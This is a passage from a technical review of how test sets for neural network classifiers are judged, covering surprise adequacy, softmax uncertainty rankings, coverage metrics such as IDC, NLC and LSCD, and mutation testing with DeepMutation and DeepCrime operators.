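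### Output probabilities as a ranking

A classifier usually ends with a softmax function, which converts its final scores into one probability per class, adding up to 1. The simplest measure of uncertainty takes the highest of these probabilities and subtracts it from 1. DeepGini, which Feng and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses all of them:

$$\text{Top softmax}(x) = 1 - \max_c p_c(x), \qquad \text{DeepGini}(x) = 1 - \sum_c p_c(x)^2$$

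Here $p_c(x)$ is the probability that the network gives to class $c$. For three inputs to a three-class network, the scores are:

| Probabilities | Top softmax | DeepGini |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

Both measures rank the first input last. DeepGini also separates the other two, because it depends on how widely the remaining probability is spread. With only two classes, DeepGini equals $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the top probability, so both measures always produce the same order.

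Neither measure needs the training data, stored traces or a choice of layer. Both work only on classifiers, like DSA, whereas LSA and MDSA also work on networks that output a number. Both also rely on the network being less confident when it is wrong, which is not always true. *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (Byun, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) points out that a network can misclassify an adversarial image with 99% confidence.

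Most comparisons of rankings use the average percentage of faults detected (APFD), a measure from ordinary software testing. If a ranking of $N$ inputs places the $M$ mispredicted ones at positions $o_1$ to $o_M$, then

$$APFD = 1 - \frac{o_1 + \dots + o_M}{NM} + \frac{1}{2N}$$

With ten inputs and errors at positions 1 and 3, APFD is 1 − 4/20 + 1/20 = 0.85. Random ordering gives about 0.5. A perfect ranking of $N$ inputs with $M$ errors gives $1 - M/2N$, which is 0.9 here, so the highest possible score drops as the network makes more errors.

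### Surprise against uncertainty

The first two comparisons, both from 2019, disagreed. Byun and colleagues trained four networks on MNIST and tested them on a larger collection of handwritten digits. They scored each ranking as a percentage of a perfect ranking's result, so the best possible score was 100. DSA computed from the last layer scored between 88.1 and 94.3, and softmax entropy, another measure of how spread out the probabilities are, scored between 87.9 and 94.8. The two scores differed by at most 0.6 points on any one network. Computing DSA from the last two layers lowered its score on three of the four networks, to 87.1 on one of them, which was four points below softmax entropy.

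Ma, Papadakis and colleagues (2019), in *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems*, found almost no relation between surprise and error. On CIFAR-10, the absolute correlation between a score and whether the network was right was 0.07 for LSA, 0.02 for DSA and 0.44 for the top probability. Results on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, were similar. However, the paper's printed formulas differ from those of Kim and colleagues. The LSA formula lacks the logarithm, and the DSA formula measures the second distance from the new input. If the code followed the printed formulas, the experiment is weak evidence about surprise adequacy as Kim and colleagues defined it.

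Weiss and Tonella largely answered this question in 2022 by comparing 39 ways of ranking inputs on three image datasets and a set of film reviews (IMDB), with 100 trained networks for each dataset. They ranked the inputs in each ordinary test set and in a second version with corrupted inputs added, such as blurred pictures or text with typing errors. The table gives the average APFD in percent, first for the ordinary set and then for the one with corrupted inputs.

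| Score | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSA | 87.5 / 65.1 | 61.0 / 64.3 | 49.8 / 47.3 | 55.8 / 56.1 |
| MDSA | 89.9 / 68.6 | 64.3 / 64.3 | 56.1 / 53.0 | 65.8 / 64.1 |
| DSA | 92.5 / 69.7 | 76.7 / 71.5 | 61.2 / 57.9 | 66.2 / 65.2 |
| DeepGini | 98.2 / 87.8 | 86.4 / 72.4 | 70.9 / 68.9 | 73.5 / 68.9 |
| Top softmax | 98.2 / 88.1 | 86.4 / 72.3 | 70.8 / 68.8 | 73.5 / 68.9 |

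DSA was the best surprise score throughout, but both uncertainty scores, DeepGini and top softmax, beat it in every column. Their advantage over the surprise scores was large and statistically significant. The differences between DeepGini and top softmax were negligible, although DeepGini takes more arithmetic than top softmax, which is just 1 minus the highest softmax probability. On CIFAR-10, LSA was no better than random ordering. The network there mispredicted about 31% of the ordinary images, so even a perfect ranking would have scored only about 85. DSA covered roughly a third of the distance from random to perfect, and DeepGini about 60%.

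Feng and colleagues had tested DeepGini on adversarial examples, where it reached an APFD above 98%. Weiss and Tonella chose corrupted inputs instead because they argue that adversarial tests are unfair to surprise and neuron coverage. Many attacks change an image only until a wrong class becomes the most probable, which leaves the right class with a high probability too, and softmax scores detect that pattern. Ma and colleagues had seen the same effect on CIFAR-10, where the correlation between top probability and error rose from 0.44 to about 0.86 once they added adversarial images.

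Surprise did relatively better at choosing images for retraining, where Weiss and Tonella found no significant difference between DSA and the simple uncertainty scores. On the reviews with corrupted text, adding the inputs that DSA chose raised accuracy by 0.48 percentage points more than adding random ones, compared with 0.37 for DeepGini. The gains were small for every method. A score can be useful for retraining without being the best at finding errors, because an unfamiliar input can be worth adding to the training data even if the network gets it right.

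### Newer selectors

Later methods have beaten both kinds of score, often by combining them with other information. *MetaSel* is designed for networks trained on one large dataset and then fine-tuned on a smaller one. It trains a separate small network to predict errors from the model's outputs before and after fine-tuning, the differences between them, and a measure of how unusual the input is for each version.

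The evaluation covered 68 fine-tuned image classifiers and concentrated on small labelling budgets, from 1% to 10% of the test inputs. It scored each method by the number of errors it found, as a percentage of the most it could have found with that budget. If a test set contains 20 errors and the tester labels ten inputs, finding seven errors scores 70%. MetaSel came first or tied for first in all 92 combinations of network and budget for moderately corrupted images. LSA, DSA and MDSA never came second. DeepGini, top softmax and a third simple softmax score together came second only six times, and most of the other second places went to methods that used several networks or an input's nearest neighbours.

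DSA again did best of the three surprise scores, but it took 165 seconds to rank the MNIST test set. MDSA and DeepGini each took about one second, so speed is no longer a reason to prefer DeepGini to MDSA. The comparison may still understate how well the surprise scores can perform, because it used the deepest layer of every network, which is often not the best one. But a tester without labelled errors would have trouble finding a better layer.

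*When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) explains why ambiguity scores and atypicality scores miss different errors. An input is ambiguous if it lies between two classes, and atypical if it is far from the training examples of its predicted class. An ambiguity score can miss a misclassified input that is far from all the training data but clearly on one side of the class boundary, while an atypicality score can miss one that is close to the boundary but surrounded by familiar examples.

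Their method, DuFP, adds an ambiguity score to an atypicality score. It estimates how dense the training examples of each class are around the new input, using the distance to its nearest neighbours. The ambiguity score compares the estimated probability of the strongest rival class with that of the predicted class. The atypicality score is one divided by the density of the predicted class. The logarithm of this score differs from LSA only in how density is estimated, so one of DuFP's two scores is a form of surprise.

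Li and colleagues compared DuFP with 22 other rankings on six datasets, each in an ordinary, a corrupted and an adversarial version. DuFP came first in 14 of the 18 cases and second in the other four. On ordinary data its lead over DeepGini was modest, for example 78.8 against 77.2 on CIFAR-10. On the adversarial version of SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, DuFP scored 65.8 and DeepGini 50.3.

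That last figure shows that uncertainty scores do not always perform well on adversarial examples. DeepGini was close to random on three of the four adversarial image sets, probably because three of the five image attacks in the study do not search for the smallest change that works and so can leave the network confident in its wrong answer. The basic neuron coverage count had the highest score on adversarial SVHN, 69.4, but did badly almost everywhere else. Results from a single set of adversarial examples are therefore a poor basis for choosing a ranking.

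Surprise scores had much lower APFD in the study than in earlier work, between 49 and 62 throughout. Li and colleagues divided the range of surprise into intervals and put inputs that reached new intervals first, which rewards variety, rather than ranking inputs from most to least surprising. Weiss and Tonella had already found a large difference between the two methods on the ordinary MNIST test set, where DSA scored 92.5 as a plain ranking and roughly 65 in the interval form. The 2026 figures are therefore stronger evidence against using surprise intervals to find errors quickly than against surprise itself.

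### Many errors, one fault

Even a perfect ranking of errors would not be a test adequacy metric. Suppose a pedestrian detector makes 20 mistakes on a large test set. Fifteen are on consecutive video frames of one unlit crossing, and the other five each have a different cause. The tester can label ten images. If one ranking puts ten frames of the crossing at the top, the tester finds ten errors but only one fault. If another selects one frame of the crossing, the five other errors and four images that the detector handles correctly, the tester finds six errors and six faults. The first ranking still scores higher on errors found within the budget, at 100% against 60%.

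Surprise and uncertainty both score each input without regard to the others. Nearly identical images produce nearly identical traces and probabilities, so they end up next to each other in the ranking. Weiss and Tonella counted every misclassified input as a separate fault, following the study they were replicating, and left diversity among the selected tests to future work. Correcting for this duplication requires grouping mispredictions by cause.

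An adequate test set also needs inputs that the network gets right. Removing every digit that closely resembles the training data from a set of handwritten digits raises the set's average surprise, but the remaining tests can't show whether the network still classifies ordinary handwriting correctly. Adding photographs of shoes also raises the average. Kim and colleagues warned against inputs that are too surprising and proposed that a good test set range from inputs much like the training data to very different ones.

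## Turning distributions into coverage of a test set

A surprise score describes a single input, but a tester usually wants to know whether a whole test set is good enough. Surprise coverage divides the range of scores into intervals and counts how many the test set reaches. Input distribution coverage counts combinations of features in the inputs. Two other metrics instead measure how widely the network's activations spread.

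### Surprise coverage

Kim and colleagues defined surprise coverage (SC) in the same 2018 paper as surprise adequacy. The tester picks an upper bound $U$, cuts the range from 0 to $U$ into $n$ equal intervals, called buckets, and works out what share of them contain at least one test input:

$$SC(X) = \frac{\left|\left\{ i : \exists x \in X,\ SA(x) \in \left(U\tfrac{i-1}{n},\ U\tfrac{i}{n}\right] \right\}\right|}{n}$$

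Here $X$ is the test set. The metric is called LSC when it is computed from LSA scores and DSC when it is computed from DSA scores. The 2023 article adds a lower bound because LSA can be negative.

Suppose $U$ is 2 and there are four buckets, each 0.5 wide. Four test images with DSA scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.7 fall in the first, second and fourth buckets, so coverage is 3/4. If the tester adds a patch of random noise that happens to score 1.2, coverage rises to 100%, just as it would for an awkwardly written digit with the same score.

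Coverage also depends on the number of buckets. The same four images cover 100% of two buckets, 75% of four and 50% of eight. Raising the upper bound to 4 while keeping four buckets also lowers coverage, from 75% to 50%. Some upper bound is necessary because an input can be arbitrarily surprising, so without one there would be infinitely many buckets to fill.

Kim and colleagues set these values by hand, using 1,000 buckets throughout but changing the ranges between papers. For LSA on one steering network, the range was 0 to 5 in 2018 and −70 to 0 in 2023. The original test images covered 48.9% of the buckets in the first range and 47.2% in the second, even though the two ranges have no bucket in common, so a coverage figure means very little unless its range is also given.

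Each input has one score, so it can fill only one bucket, whereas a single test of an ordinary program can run hundreds of lines. With 1,000 buckets, a set of 500 images can't score above 50%. It is also unclear how high a good test set could score. In the 2023 article, Kim and colleagues added 5,000 adversarial images to the MNIST test set and still left 258 of the 1,000 DSA buckets empty. Perhaps no legible digit could fill them, in which case 74.2% is close to the maximum.

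### The evidence for surprise coverage

The first experiment checked whether coverage rises as a test set becomes more varied. In 2018, Kim and colleagues started with 10,000 ordinary test images and added 1,000 adversarial images from each of five attacks, one attack at a time. They compared surprise coverage with basic neuron coverage (NC) and its refinements, including *k*-multisection (KMNC) and boundary coverage (NBC). The table shows the percentage coverage for the ordinary images alone and after adding the images from all five attacks.

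| Images | LSC | DSC | NC | KMNC | NBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 29.5 → 62.0 | 46.0 → 72.3 | 42.7 → 45.5 | 68.4 → 77.4 | 6.5 → 43.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.2 → 63.2 | 66.2 → 84.1 | 26.2 → 27.0 | 28.8 → 34.4 | 6.6 → 24.8 |

Coverage rose under every criterion, though only slightly for basic neuron coverage. Kim and colleagues concluded that surprise coverage correlates with the other criteria, except basic neuron coverage. They wanted this correlation because without it, surprise coverage might be measuring something other than input diversity.

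The agreement is weak support. None of these metrics can fall when a tester adds inputs, so those with room to rise will tend to rise together whether or not they measure the same thing. The experiment also lacked a control that added 5,000 ordinary images, so it can't separate the effect of new kinds of image from that of more images. And neuron counts are a poor standard for comparison, because Harel-Canada and colleagues found that raising neuron coverage often made a test set worse at exposing a network's failures.

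The second experiment used surprise to choose images for retraining. Kim and colleagues took four overlapping parts of the range of surprise: the lowest quarter, the lower half, the lowest three quarters, and the full range. From each part they drew 100 adversarial or synthetic images at random, trained the network on them for five more passes, and measured its performance on all the images of that kind. They repeated this 20 times for each of 23 combinations of network, surprise score and type of altered image. The full range gave the best result in 13 of the 23 combinations, compared with the roughly six expected if the choice of range made no difference.

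The abstract reports that sampling more broadly improved accuracy by up to 77.5%. This is a relative gain for the MNIST network under the one-step FGSM attack, with DSA as the score. In the preprint's results table, accuracy rises from 15.60% to 27.69%, which matches the 77.5%. The text gives the second figure as 28.69%, which would be a gain of 84%, so this is probably a typo. The absolute gain was 12 percentage points, and the retrained network still misclassified more than 70% of the attacked images. With LSA in place of DSA on the same attack, sampling from the full range gave the lowest accuracy of the four ranges, 23.70%, and sampling from the lowest three quarters gave the highest, 29.66%.

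The gain was much smaller when Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment for the 2023 article. Accuracy in the same comparison rose from 24.57% to 28.86%, a relative gain of 17%. The full range was best in 39 of 66 combinations, a similar share to before, but the differences were mostly small. On CIFAR-100, retraining on images from any of the four ranges made the network less accurate against one attack, BIM-A. In the article, Kim and colleagues withdraw part of their earlier conclusion and caution against using surprise alone to guide retraining.

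Another problem with the design is that a random draw from the full range is close to a random draw from all the altered images, because it leaves out only those beyond the bounds. The condition that performed best was therefore the one that used surprise least. The experiment suggests that testers shouldn't restrict retraining to unsurprising images, but it does not show that filling surprise buckets works better than ignoring surprise.

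Even with well-chosen bounds, surprise coverage reduces each input to one number. A thick 4 and a slanted 7 with the same score fall into the same bucket, so once one is in the test set, adding the other doesn't increase coverage. The buckets aren't separated by class either, so a test set containing only 7s could in principle reach full coverage.

### Input distribution coverage

*Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023) describes inputs along several dimensions instead of one. Its motivating example is dSprites, a collection of artificial images that each show one white shape on a black background. Each image has 64 by 64 pixels, or 4,096 numbers, but only five features vary: shape, size, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position. A tester who knew these features could check which combinations a test set contains. Nobody has such a list for photographs or handwriting,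 so input distribution coverage (IDC) learns a substitute from the training data.

It does this with a variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two networks trained together. The first, the encoder, compresses an image into a short list of numbers called latent dimensions. The second, the decoder, tries to rebuild the image from that list. If the rebuilt images resemble the originals, the list must hold most of what distinguishes one image from another. In a VAE, the encoder produces a small bell curve for each dimension, with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the decoder works from a random point drawn from those curves. Training minimises

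$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[\log p(x|z)\right] + \beta \, KL\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term penalises poor reconstructions of the image $x$ from the latent point $z$. The second uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, to penalise encodings $q(z|x)$ that are far from a bell curve $p(z)$ with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The weight $\beta$ is 1 in the basic version.

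The second term matters for coverage because it gives the latent space a known shape. If every dimension roughly follows the same bell curve, a program can divide each one into intervals of equal probability and calculate which regions should contain realistic images. The activations inside an ordinary classifier are not guaranteed to follow a known distribution.

IDC then processes a test set in five steps:

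1. An out-of-distribution filter removes inputs unlike the training data.
2. The encoder converts each remaining image into a list of numbers, using the mean $\mu$ for each dimension. IDC drops "noise dimensions", which hardly vary from one image to the next.
3. IDC discards points in very improbable parts of the latent space.
4. It replaces each number with the interval it falls in.
5. It counts the combinations of intervals that appear in the test set.

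For the first step, Dola and colleagues use a score called likelihood regret. A program calculates an image's likelihood under a trained VAE, trains the encoder a little more on that one image, and measures how much the likelihood improves. The likelihood of a familiar image improves only slightly, because the encoder already handles it well. For dSprites, the team suggests a cut-off of 40.3, which best separates dSprites images from digits, clothing, Japanese characters, plain single-colour images and random noise. These are easy cases, so although a cut-off chosen this way should reject the noise image that completed the surprise coverage example, it is less clear whether it would reject a badly smudged digit.

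The third step relies on the fact that most points in a high-dimensional normal distribution lie in a shell around the centre, with hardly any near the centre itself. In five dimensions, 99.99% of the probability lies between 0.25 and 5.22 units from the centre, and IDC ignores points outside that shell. The tester can choose a lower percentage for a less critical system.

The counting in the last step comes from combinatorial testing, an established method for ordinary software. With ten settings of five values each, testing every configuration takes 9,765,625 tests. Combinatorial testing asks only that every combination of some small number $t$ of settings appear in at least one test. For $k$ latent dimensions with $p$ intervals each,

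$$IDC = \frac{\text{number of } t\text{-way combinations in the test set}}{\text{number of feasible } t\text{-way combinations}}, \qquad \text{feasible combinations} \le \binom{k}{t}\,p^t$$

Suppose a digit VAE has three dimensions that happen to correspond to slant, thickness and size, each cut into low and high. There are three pairs of dimensions and four combinations for each pair, which makes 12. One input contains three pairs, so covering all 12 takes at least four inputs. These four are enough:

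| Input | Slant | Thickness | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | low | low | low |
| B | low | high | high |
| C | high | low | high |
| D | high | high | low |

Slant and thickness appear in all four combinations, and so do the other two pairs of features. Four upright digits covering every mix of thickness and size would include only 8 of the 12 pairs, or 67%, because none has a high slant. With $t = 2$, IDC doesn't require every combination of all three features. The table has no thick, slanted, large digit, so a network that failed only on those would pass a test set with full pairwise coverage. Setting $t$ to 3 would cover that combination but would require eight inputs.

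Dola and colleagues give a small example using dSprites. The filter removes one of four test images, which is entirely black. With five dimensions, four intervals each and $t = 1$, there are 20 intervals to cover, and the other three images cover 11 of them, or 55%. Two well-chosen points in the latent space cover the remaining nine, and the decoder can turn those points into images. With surprise coverage, a tester can't tell from an empty bucket what the missing image should look like.

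### How well input distribution coverage works

To check whether IDC responds to features and not just to the number of tests, the team used dSprites, a dataset whose true features are known. They compared adding images with a feature value missing from the test set, such as a new shape, with adding nine times as many images that had no new value. The surprise coverage experiment had no such control. They concluded that IDC measures the feature combinations in a test set, and that retraining the VAE with different random starting weights made little difference.

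They then ran experiments on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and, in one case, ImageNet. They report that coverage rose with the number of fault-revealing inputs in a test set, and that IDC was more sensitive than neuron coverage or surprise coverage to tests from three automatic generators. Part of that sensitivity comes from how they set the metric up. They found that coverage of feature pairs saturated too early, so they counted combinations of three. They also chose 20 intervals per dimension so that no ordinary test set would cover more than 80%, which left plenty of room for IDC to rise.

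The percentages thus depend on choices as much as those of surprise coverage do, and they also depend on the VAE. One VAE for CIFAR-10 had 11 useful dimensions and another had 63. With 20 intervals and three-way combinations, the first gives 1.3 million combinations to cover and the second 318 million, before removing infeasible ones. Dola and colleagues found that IDC could distinguish more varied test sets from less varied ones with any of the VAEs they tried, but a target such as 70% coverage would mean something different for each VAE.

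IDC is a black-box metric, so it depends only on the inputs and not on the network under test. A tester can calculate it without access to the network's activations, and doesn't have to repeat the work when developers retrain the network on the same data. But an accurate digit classifier and a useless one get the same coverage from the same test set. If a network is fragile on thin, slanted digits, those digits get no extra weight in IDC. The VAE may also discard fine detail that the network relies on. Two images that differ only by an adversarial perturbation could have nearly the same latent description, even though the network classifies only one of them correctly. Dola and colleagues regard black-box and white-box metrics as complementary, which seems right.

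A harder problem is that IDC, like neuron coverage, inherits the gaps in the training data. If a pedestrian detector's training images all show daylight, the VAE would probably not learn a dimension for darkness. The filter might then remove night images as out-of-distribution, and a test set with no night scenes could reach full coverage. The filter keeps invalid inputs from raising the score, but it cannot distinguish them from valid inputs that the developers forgot to include in the training data.

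The decoder can also generate tests on demand. *Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) applies combinatorial testing to the latent space to construct diverse test sets, and can target rare regions where faults may be more likely. Dola's doctoral thesis, *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models*, reports that the generated tests reach 100% adequacy. This is useful for producing tests, but it makes a full score less informative, since anyone who runs the generator can get one.

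### Measuring spread directly

Bucket counts and interval sizes are arbitrary, and Neural Coverage (NLC) was an attempt to do without them. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, start from the idea that a network's layers approximate distributions, and judge a test set by the distribution of outputs it produces in each layer. For a layer of $m$ neurons, they take the covariance matrix of the neurons' outputs over the test set, add up the absolute values of all its entries, and divide by $m^2$. The final score is the sum over all layers:

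$$NLC = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{m_l^2} \sum_{i=1}^{m_l}\sum_{j=1}^{m_l} \left|\mathrm{cov}(o_i, o_j)\right|$$

where $o_i$ is the output of neuron $i$. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and two test inputs produce the outputs (1, 2) and (3, 6). The variances are 1 and 4 and the covariance is 2, which appears twice in the matrix, so the layer scores (1 + 4 + 2 + 2)/4 = 2.25.

Yuan and colleagues listed eight requirements for a coverage metric, including that it describe continuous outputs precisely, account for correlations between neurons, and have no settings to choose. In their analysis, only NLC met all eight. Kim and colleagues argue in their 2026 review that, in meeting them, NLC lost the properties that make a coverage metric usable. Besides the falling scores and the dependence on test order, NLC has no maximum. Yuan and colleagues simply advise developers to raise it as high as possible,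 which doesn't tell them when to stop testing.

The reviewers also question whether the sum captures how neurons vary together. They compare two covariance matrices for a three-neuron layer in which every neuron has a variance of 4. In the first, neuron 2 has a covariance of 1 with both neurons 1 and 3, which have a covariance of 0 with each other. In the second, neurons 1 and 3 have a covariance of 2, and neuron 2 has a covariance of 0 with both. The entries of each matrix add up to 16, so NLC is the same. The reviewers suggest using the determinant instead, which measures the volume of the cloud of outputs and is 56 for the first matrix and 48 for the second. They accept that this would not fix the other problems. It would also create a new one, since a single neuron with constant output makes the determinant zero, and such neurons are common in networks that use ReLU.

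Summing over layers is also a problem because it gives more weight to layers with larger outputs, which have larger variances. If one layer's outputs were ten times as large, its contribution would be a hundred times as large. In the networks that the reviewers tested, the last layer supplied more than 89% of the total, so the metric mostly described that layer, although it was meant to describe all of them.

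The reviewers also objected to how Yuan and colleagues validated NLC. With no agreed measure of test quality, Yuan and colleagues ranked some test sets by reasoning about which should be better, then checked which metrics reproduced the ranking. In one comparison, they took the original 10,000 test images and a set made from 1,000 of them by adding adversarial perturbations too weak to change the network's predictions. They argued that the original set must be better, and NLC was the only metric that ranked it higher. The reviewers replied that such perturbations push images towards the boundary between classes, where a slightly altered network might fail. They made 101 faulty copies of a CIFAR-10 network and found that the original images exposed 44 of them and the perturbed images 46. That difference is too small to show that the perturbed set is better, but the result undermines the claim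 that the original set must be.

Surprise coverage avoids most of these faults because it uses buckets. Its value can't fall when tests are added, doesn't depend on their order, and can't exceed 100%. But it requires an arbitrary range and number of buckets, which NLC was designed to avoid. The reviewers think a continuous metric with these properties may be possible, perhaps one based on volume, though it could take a lot of computation and be hard to express as a percentage.

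### Distance from the class centres

Latent Space Class Dispersion (LSCD), which Vekariya and colleagues proposed in 2025, is another continuous metric. It measures how far the test inputs lie, on average, from the centre of their true class:

$$LSCD_i = \frac{1}{|S_i|}\sum_{x \in S_i} \|\alpha_N(x) - \mu_i\|, \qquad LSCD = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} LSCD_i$$

Here $S_i$ is the set of test inputs in class $i$, $\mu_i$ is the mean activation trace of that class in the training data, and $C$ is the number of classes. If the test inputs of one class are at distances 1 and 3 from their class mean and the only test input of the other class is at distance 4, the class scores are 2 and 4, and LSCD is 3. Adding an input to the first class at distance 1 lowers its score to 1.67, so LSCD, like NLC, can fall as the test set grows.

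Vekariya and colleagues suggest comparing a test set's LSCD with that of the training data. For MNIST these were 25.27 and 25.10, which they take as a sign that the standard test images leave much of the latent space untested. They then altered images with blur, fog, contrast changes and similar effects, and kept those the network misclassified. LSCD on these "corner cases" was about 57. It also rose on German traffic signs and SVHN house numbers. An automatic validity check accepted 99.56% of the corner cases, so few were meaningless.

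DSC also rose on MNIST and the traffic signs, but on the SVHN house numbers it fell from 0.62 to about 0.5. The paper attributes the fall to outliers in the training data. A simpler explanation is the size of the test sets. MNIST and the traffic signs had more corner cases than original test images, whereas SVHN had about 14,000 corner cases and 26,032 original images, and a smaller set is likely to fill fewer buckets. LSCD is an average, so it does not have this problem. But the network got every corner case wrong, and such images tend to lie far from the centre of their true class. A high LSCD may therefore reflect little more than a high error rate.

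The paper's main result is that LSCD correlates strongly with mutation score. Vekariya and colleagues trained 129 mutants with faults such as wrong labels, missing training data and a badly chosen learning rate. For each mutant they calculated LSCD, DSC and the mutation score, defined as the share of test inputs on which the mutant and the original network disagree. Averaged over the three datasets, the correlation with mutation score was 0.87 for LSCD and 0.25 for DSC. They conclude that LSCD could replace mutation testing with much less computation.

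The same table of results contains a stronger correlation, of −0.954, between mutation score and plain accuracy. This is expected because the mutation score is close to the mutant's error rate. The original networks classified between 92.8% and 99.7% of the test images correctly, so when a mutant disagrees with the original, the mutant is usually wrong. LSCD needs the true labels, and a tester who has them can calculate accuracy directly.

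Some of the statistics are also odd. For DSC on SVHN, the paper reports a correlation of 0.020 over 42 mutants with a p-value of 0.00, but a correlation that small would normally have a p-value of about 0.9. The 0.020 is an average over several bucket counts, so the individual correlations may have been strong but opposite in sign. If so, whether DSC appeared to rise or fall with mutation score depended on the bucket count.

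The more serious limitation is that the correlation compares mutants, while a test adequacy metric has to compare test sets. The correlation shows that LSCD tends to be higher on networks that faults have damaged more. But a developer has one network and several candidate test sets, and needs to know whether the set with the highest LSCD would also expose the most faults. Testing this would require scoring many test sets on the original network and counting the mutants each one detects.

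## Making faulty copies of a network

Mutation testing is an old way of judging tests of ordinary software by counting the planted faults they detect. For a neural network, a tester can plant the faults in the trained weights, which is quick, or in the training data or code, which requires retraining the network for each faulty copy, or mutant.

### Mutation testing of ordinary programs

Suppose an online shop's program adds the price of an order to its shipping cost. A mutation operator is a rule for making faults, and a common one replaces a plus sign with a minus. In a test with a price of 20 and shipping of 0, both the original and the faulty copy, called a mutant, return 20, so the mutant survives. With shipping of 5, the original returns 25 and the mutant returns 15, so that test kills the mutant. If the developers had only written tests with free shipping, they could have seen from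 the surviving mutant that they needed one with a shipping charge.

Programmers rarely make exactly this mistake, but mutation testing doesn't require them to, because it relies on the coupling effect, the hypothesis that tests sensitive enough to catch small faults will also catch most larger ones. A larger fault usually changes more outputs, so it should be easier to detect. *TEASMA* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2023), which presents a method for assessing neural network test sets, notes that research on ordinary software has found a strong association between mutants and real faults.

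The program that trains a neural network is also ordinary code, so a tester could try existing mutation tools on it. Jahangirova and Tonella (2019), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Mutation Operators for Deep Learning Systems*, tried one such tool on five training programs of 52 to 176 lines, and it produced 389 mutants. They excluded 68 that removed an essential command, such as the one that starts the training, or interfered with the accuracy calculation. Another 176 failed with an error, most often because the data no longer had the right shape for a layer. Of the remaining 145, only 50 caused a statistically significant drop in accuracy on the largest test set available, so only about one in eight of the original 389 mutants was useful.

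The low yield is not surprising, because a training program mostly passes settings to a software library and so contains little logic to mutate. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018) add in *DeepMutation* that even a slight edit can make accuracy so poor early in training that a developer would notice without any tests. They proposed operators designed for neural networks instead.

### Changing a trained network

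Eight of DeepMutation's operators are post-training operators, which alter a copy of the finished network:

| Operator | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Gaussian fuzzing | Replaces a weight with a random value from a bell curve centred on the original weight |
| Weight shuffling | Shuffles the weights on the connections coming into a neuron |
| Neuron effect blocking | Sets the weights on a neuron's outgoing connections to zero |
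| Neuron activation inverse | Reverses the sign of a neuron's total before the activation function |
| Neuron switch | Swaps two neurons in the same layer |
| Layer deactivation | Cancels a layer's effect, as if it had been deleted |
| Layer addition | Inserts a layer, for example a copy of an existing one |
| Activation function removal | Removes the activation function from a whole layer |

Blocking is the easiest to follow by hand. Suppose a network has three neurons in its last hidden layer, and its output layer selects whichever of two classes, A or B, has the higher score. The score for A is three times the first neuron's activation plus twice the second's. The score for B is the first neuron's activation plus three times the third's. The table shows the scores for two test images, P and Q, before and after blocking the second neuron.

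| Image | Activations | Original scores | Scores after blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 3, 2 | A 9, B 7 | A 3, B 7 |
| Q | 4, 1, 1 | A 14, B 7 | A 12, B 7 |

If both images belong to class A, the original network gets both right. The mutant gets P wrong, so P kills it, but a test set containing only Q would miss the fault.

Gaussian fuzzing shows the same difference more gradually. The weight from the second neuron to class A is 2. Image P changes class once that weight falls below about 1.33, but Q changes only once it falls below −5. If the bell curve has a standard deviation of 0.5, about 9% of random draws are low enough to change P's class. Changing Q's class would take a draw 14 standard deviations below the original weight, which will practically never happen. As Ma and colleagues expected, inputs close to the boundary between classes kill more mutants, so a mutation score favours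 test sets that contain them.

The inverse and blocking operators have the same effect on some images. If a neuron's total is 3, reversing its sign gives −3, which ReLU turns into zero, the same output that blocking gives. If the total is negative, the inverse operator instead activates a neuron that should be inactive. Swapping two neurons is a fault only if their outgoing weights stay where they are, because moving those too would leave the network's function unchanged.

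By default, DeepMutation mutates a random 1% of a network's weights or neurons. Deactivating a layer works only if the layer's input and output have the same shape, and Jahangirova and Tonella found no such layer in three of their five networks.

Shen and colleagues published a similar framework, MuNN, in the same year. Its five operators change weights, change the constants added to neurons' totals, delete input neurons, delete hidden neurons, and replace activation functions. *DeepMutation++* (Hu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) presents a tool that implements DeepMutation's post-training operators and adds nine more for recurrent networks, which process sequences such as speech.

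The right proportion of neurons to mutate varies greatly between networks. Jahangirova and Tonella mutated 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10% of the neurons. On both of their digit classifiers, weight shuffling had no detectable effect below 5%, but at 10% even the weakest test sets killed the mutants. On two CIFAR-10 networks and a steering network, the effect was detectable at 0.1%, and the weakest test sets killed the mutants from 0.5% upward. The default of 1% would have been too weak for the digit classifiers and too strong for the other three networks.

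### Changing the data or the training program

Pre-training operators introduce the fault before training, so the network learns from faulty data or through a faulty procedure. Of DeepMutation's eight pre-training operators, five duplicate, mislabel, remove, reorder or add noise to training data, and three add or remove parts of the network in the training program.

Ma and colleagues applied the data operators to 1% of the training data. Jahangirova and Tonella later found that most data operators had no detectable effect until they changed at least 25% of the data or of one class. Duplicating and reordering data had no detectable effect at any setting. Many of DeepMutation's 1% mutants therefore probably differed from the original network no more than a second, fault-free training run would have.

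Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021) designed the operators in *DeepCrime* to imitate human mistakes, which Ma and colleagues had not intended theirs to do. They based the operators on records of real faults, mainly a catalogue of 92 fault types compiled from interviews with developers, Stack Overflow questions and GitHub bug reports. Two of the researchers went through the underlying reports, discarded faults that always crash the program, because any test would reveal those, and proposed operators that mimic the rest. For the interview material, they agreed immediately on 42 of 49 items and resolved the other seven in a meeting.

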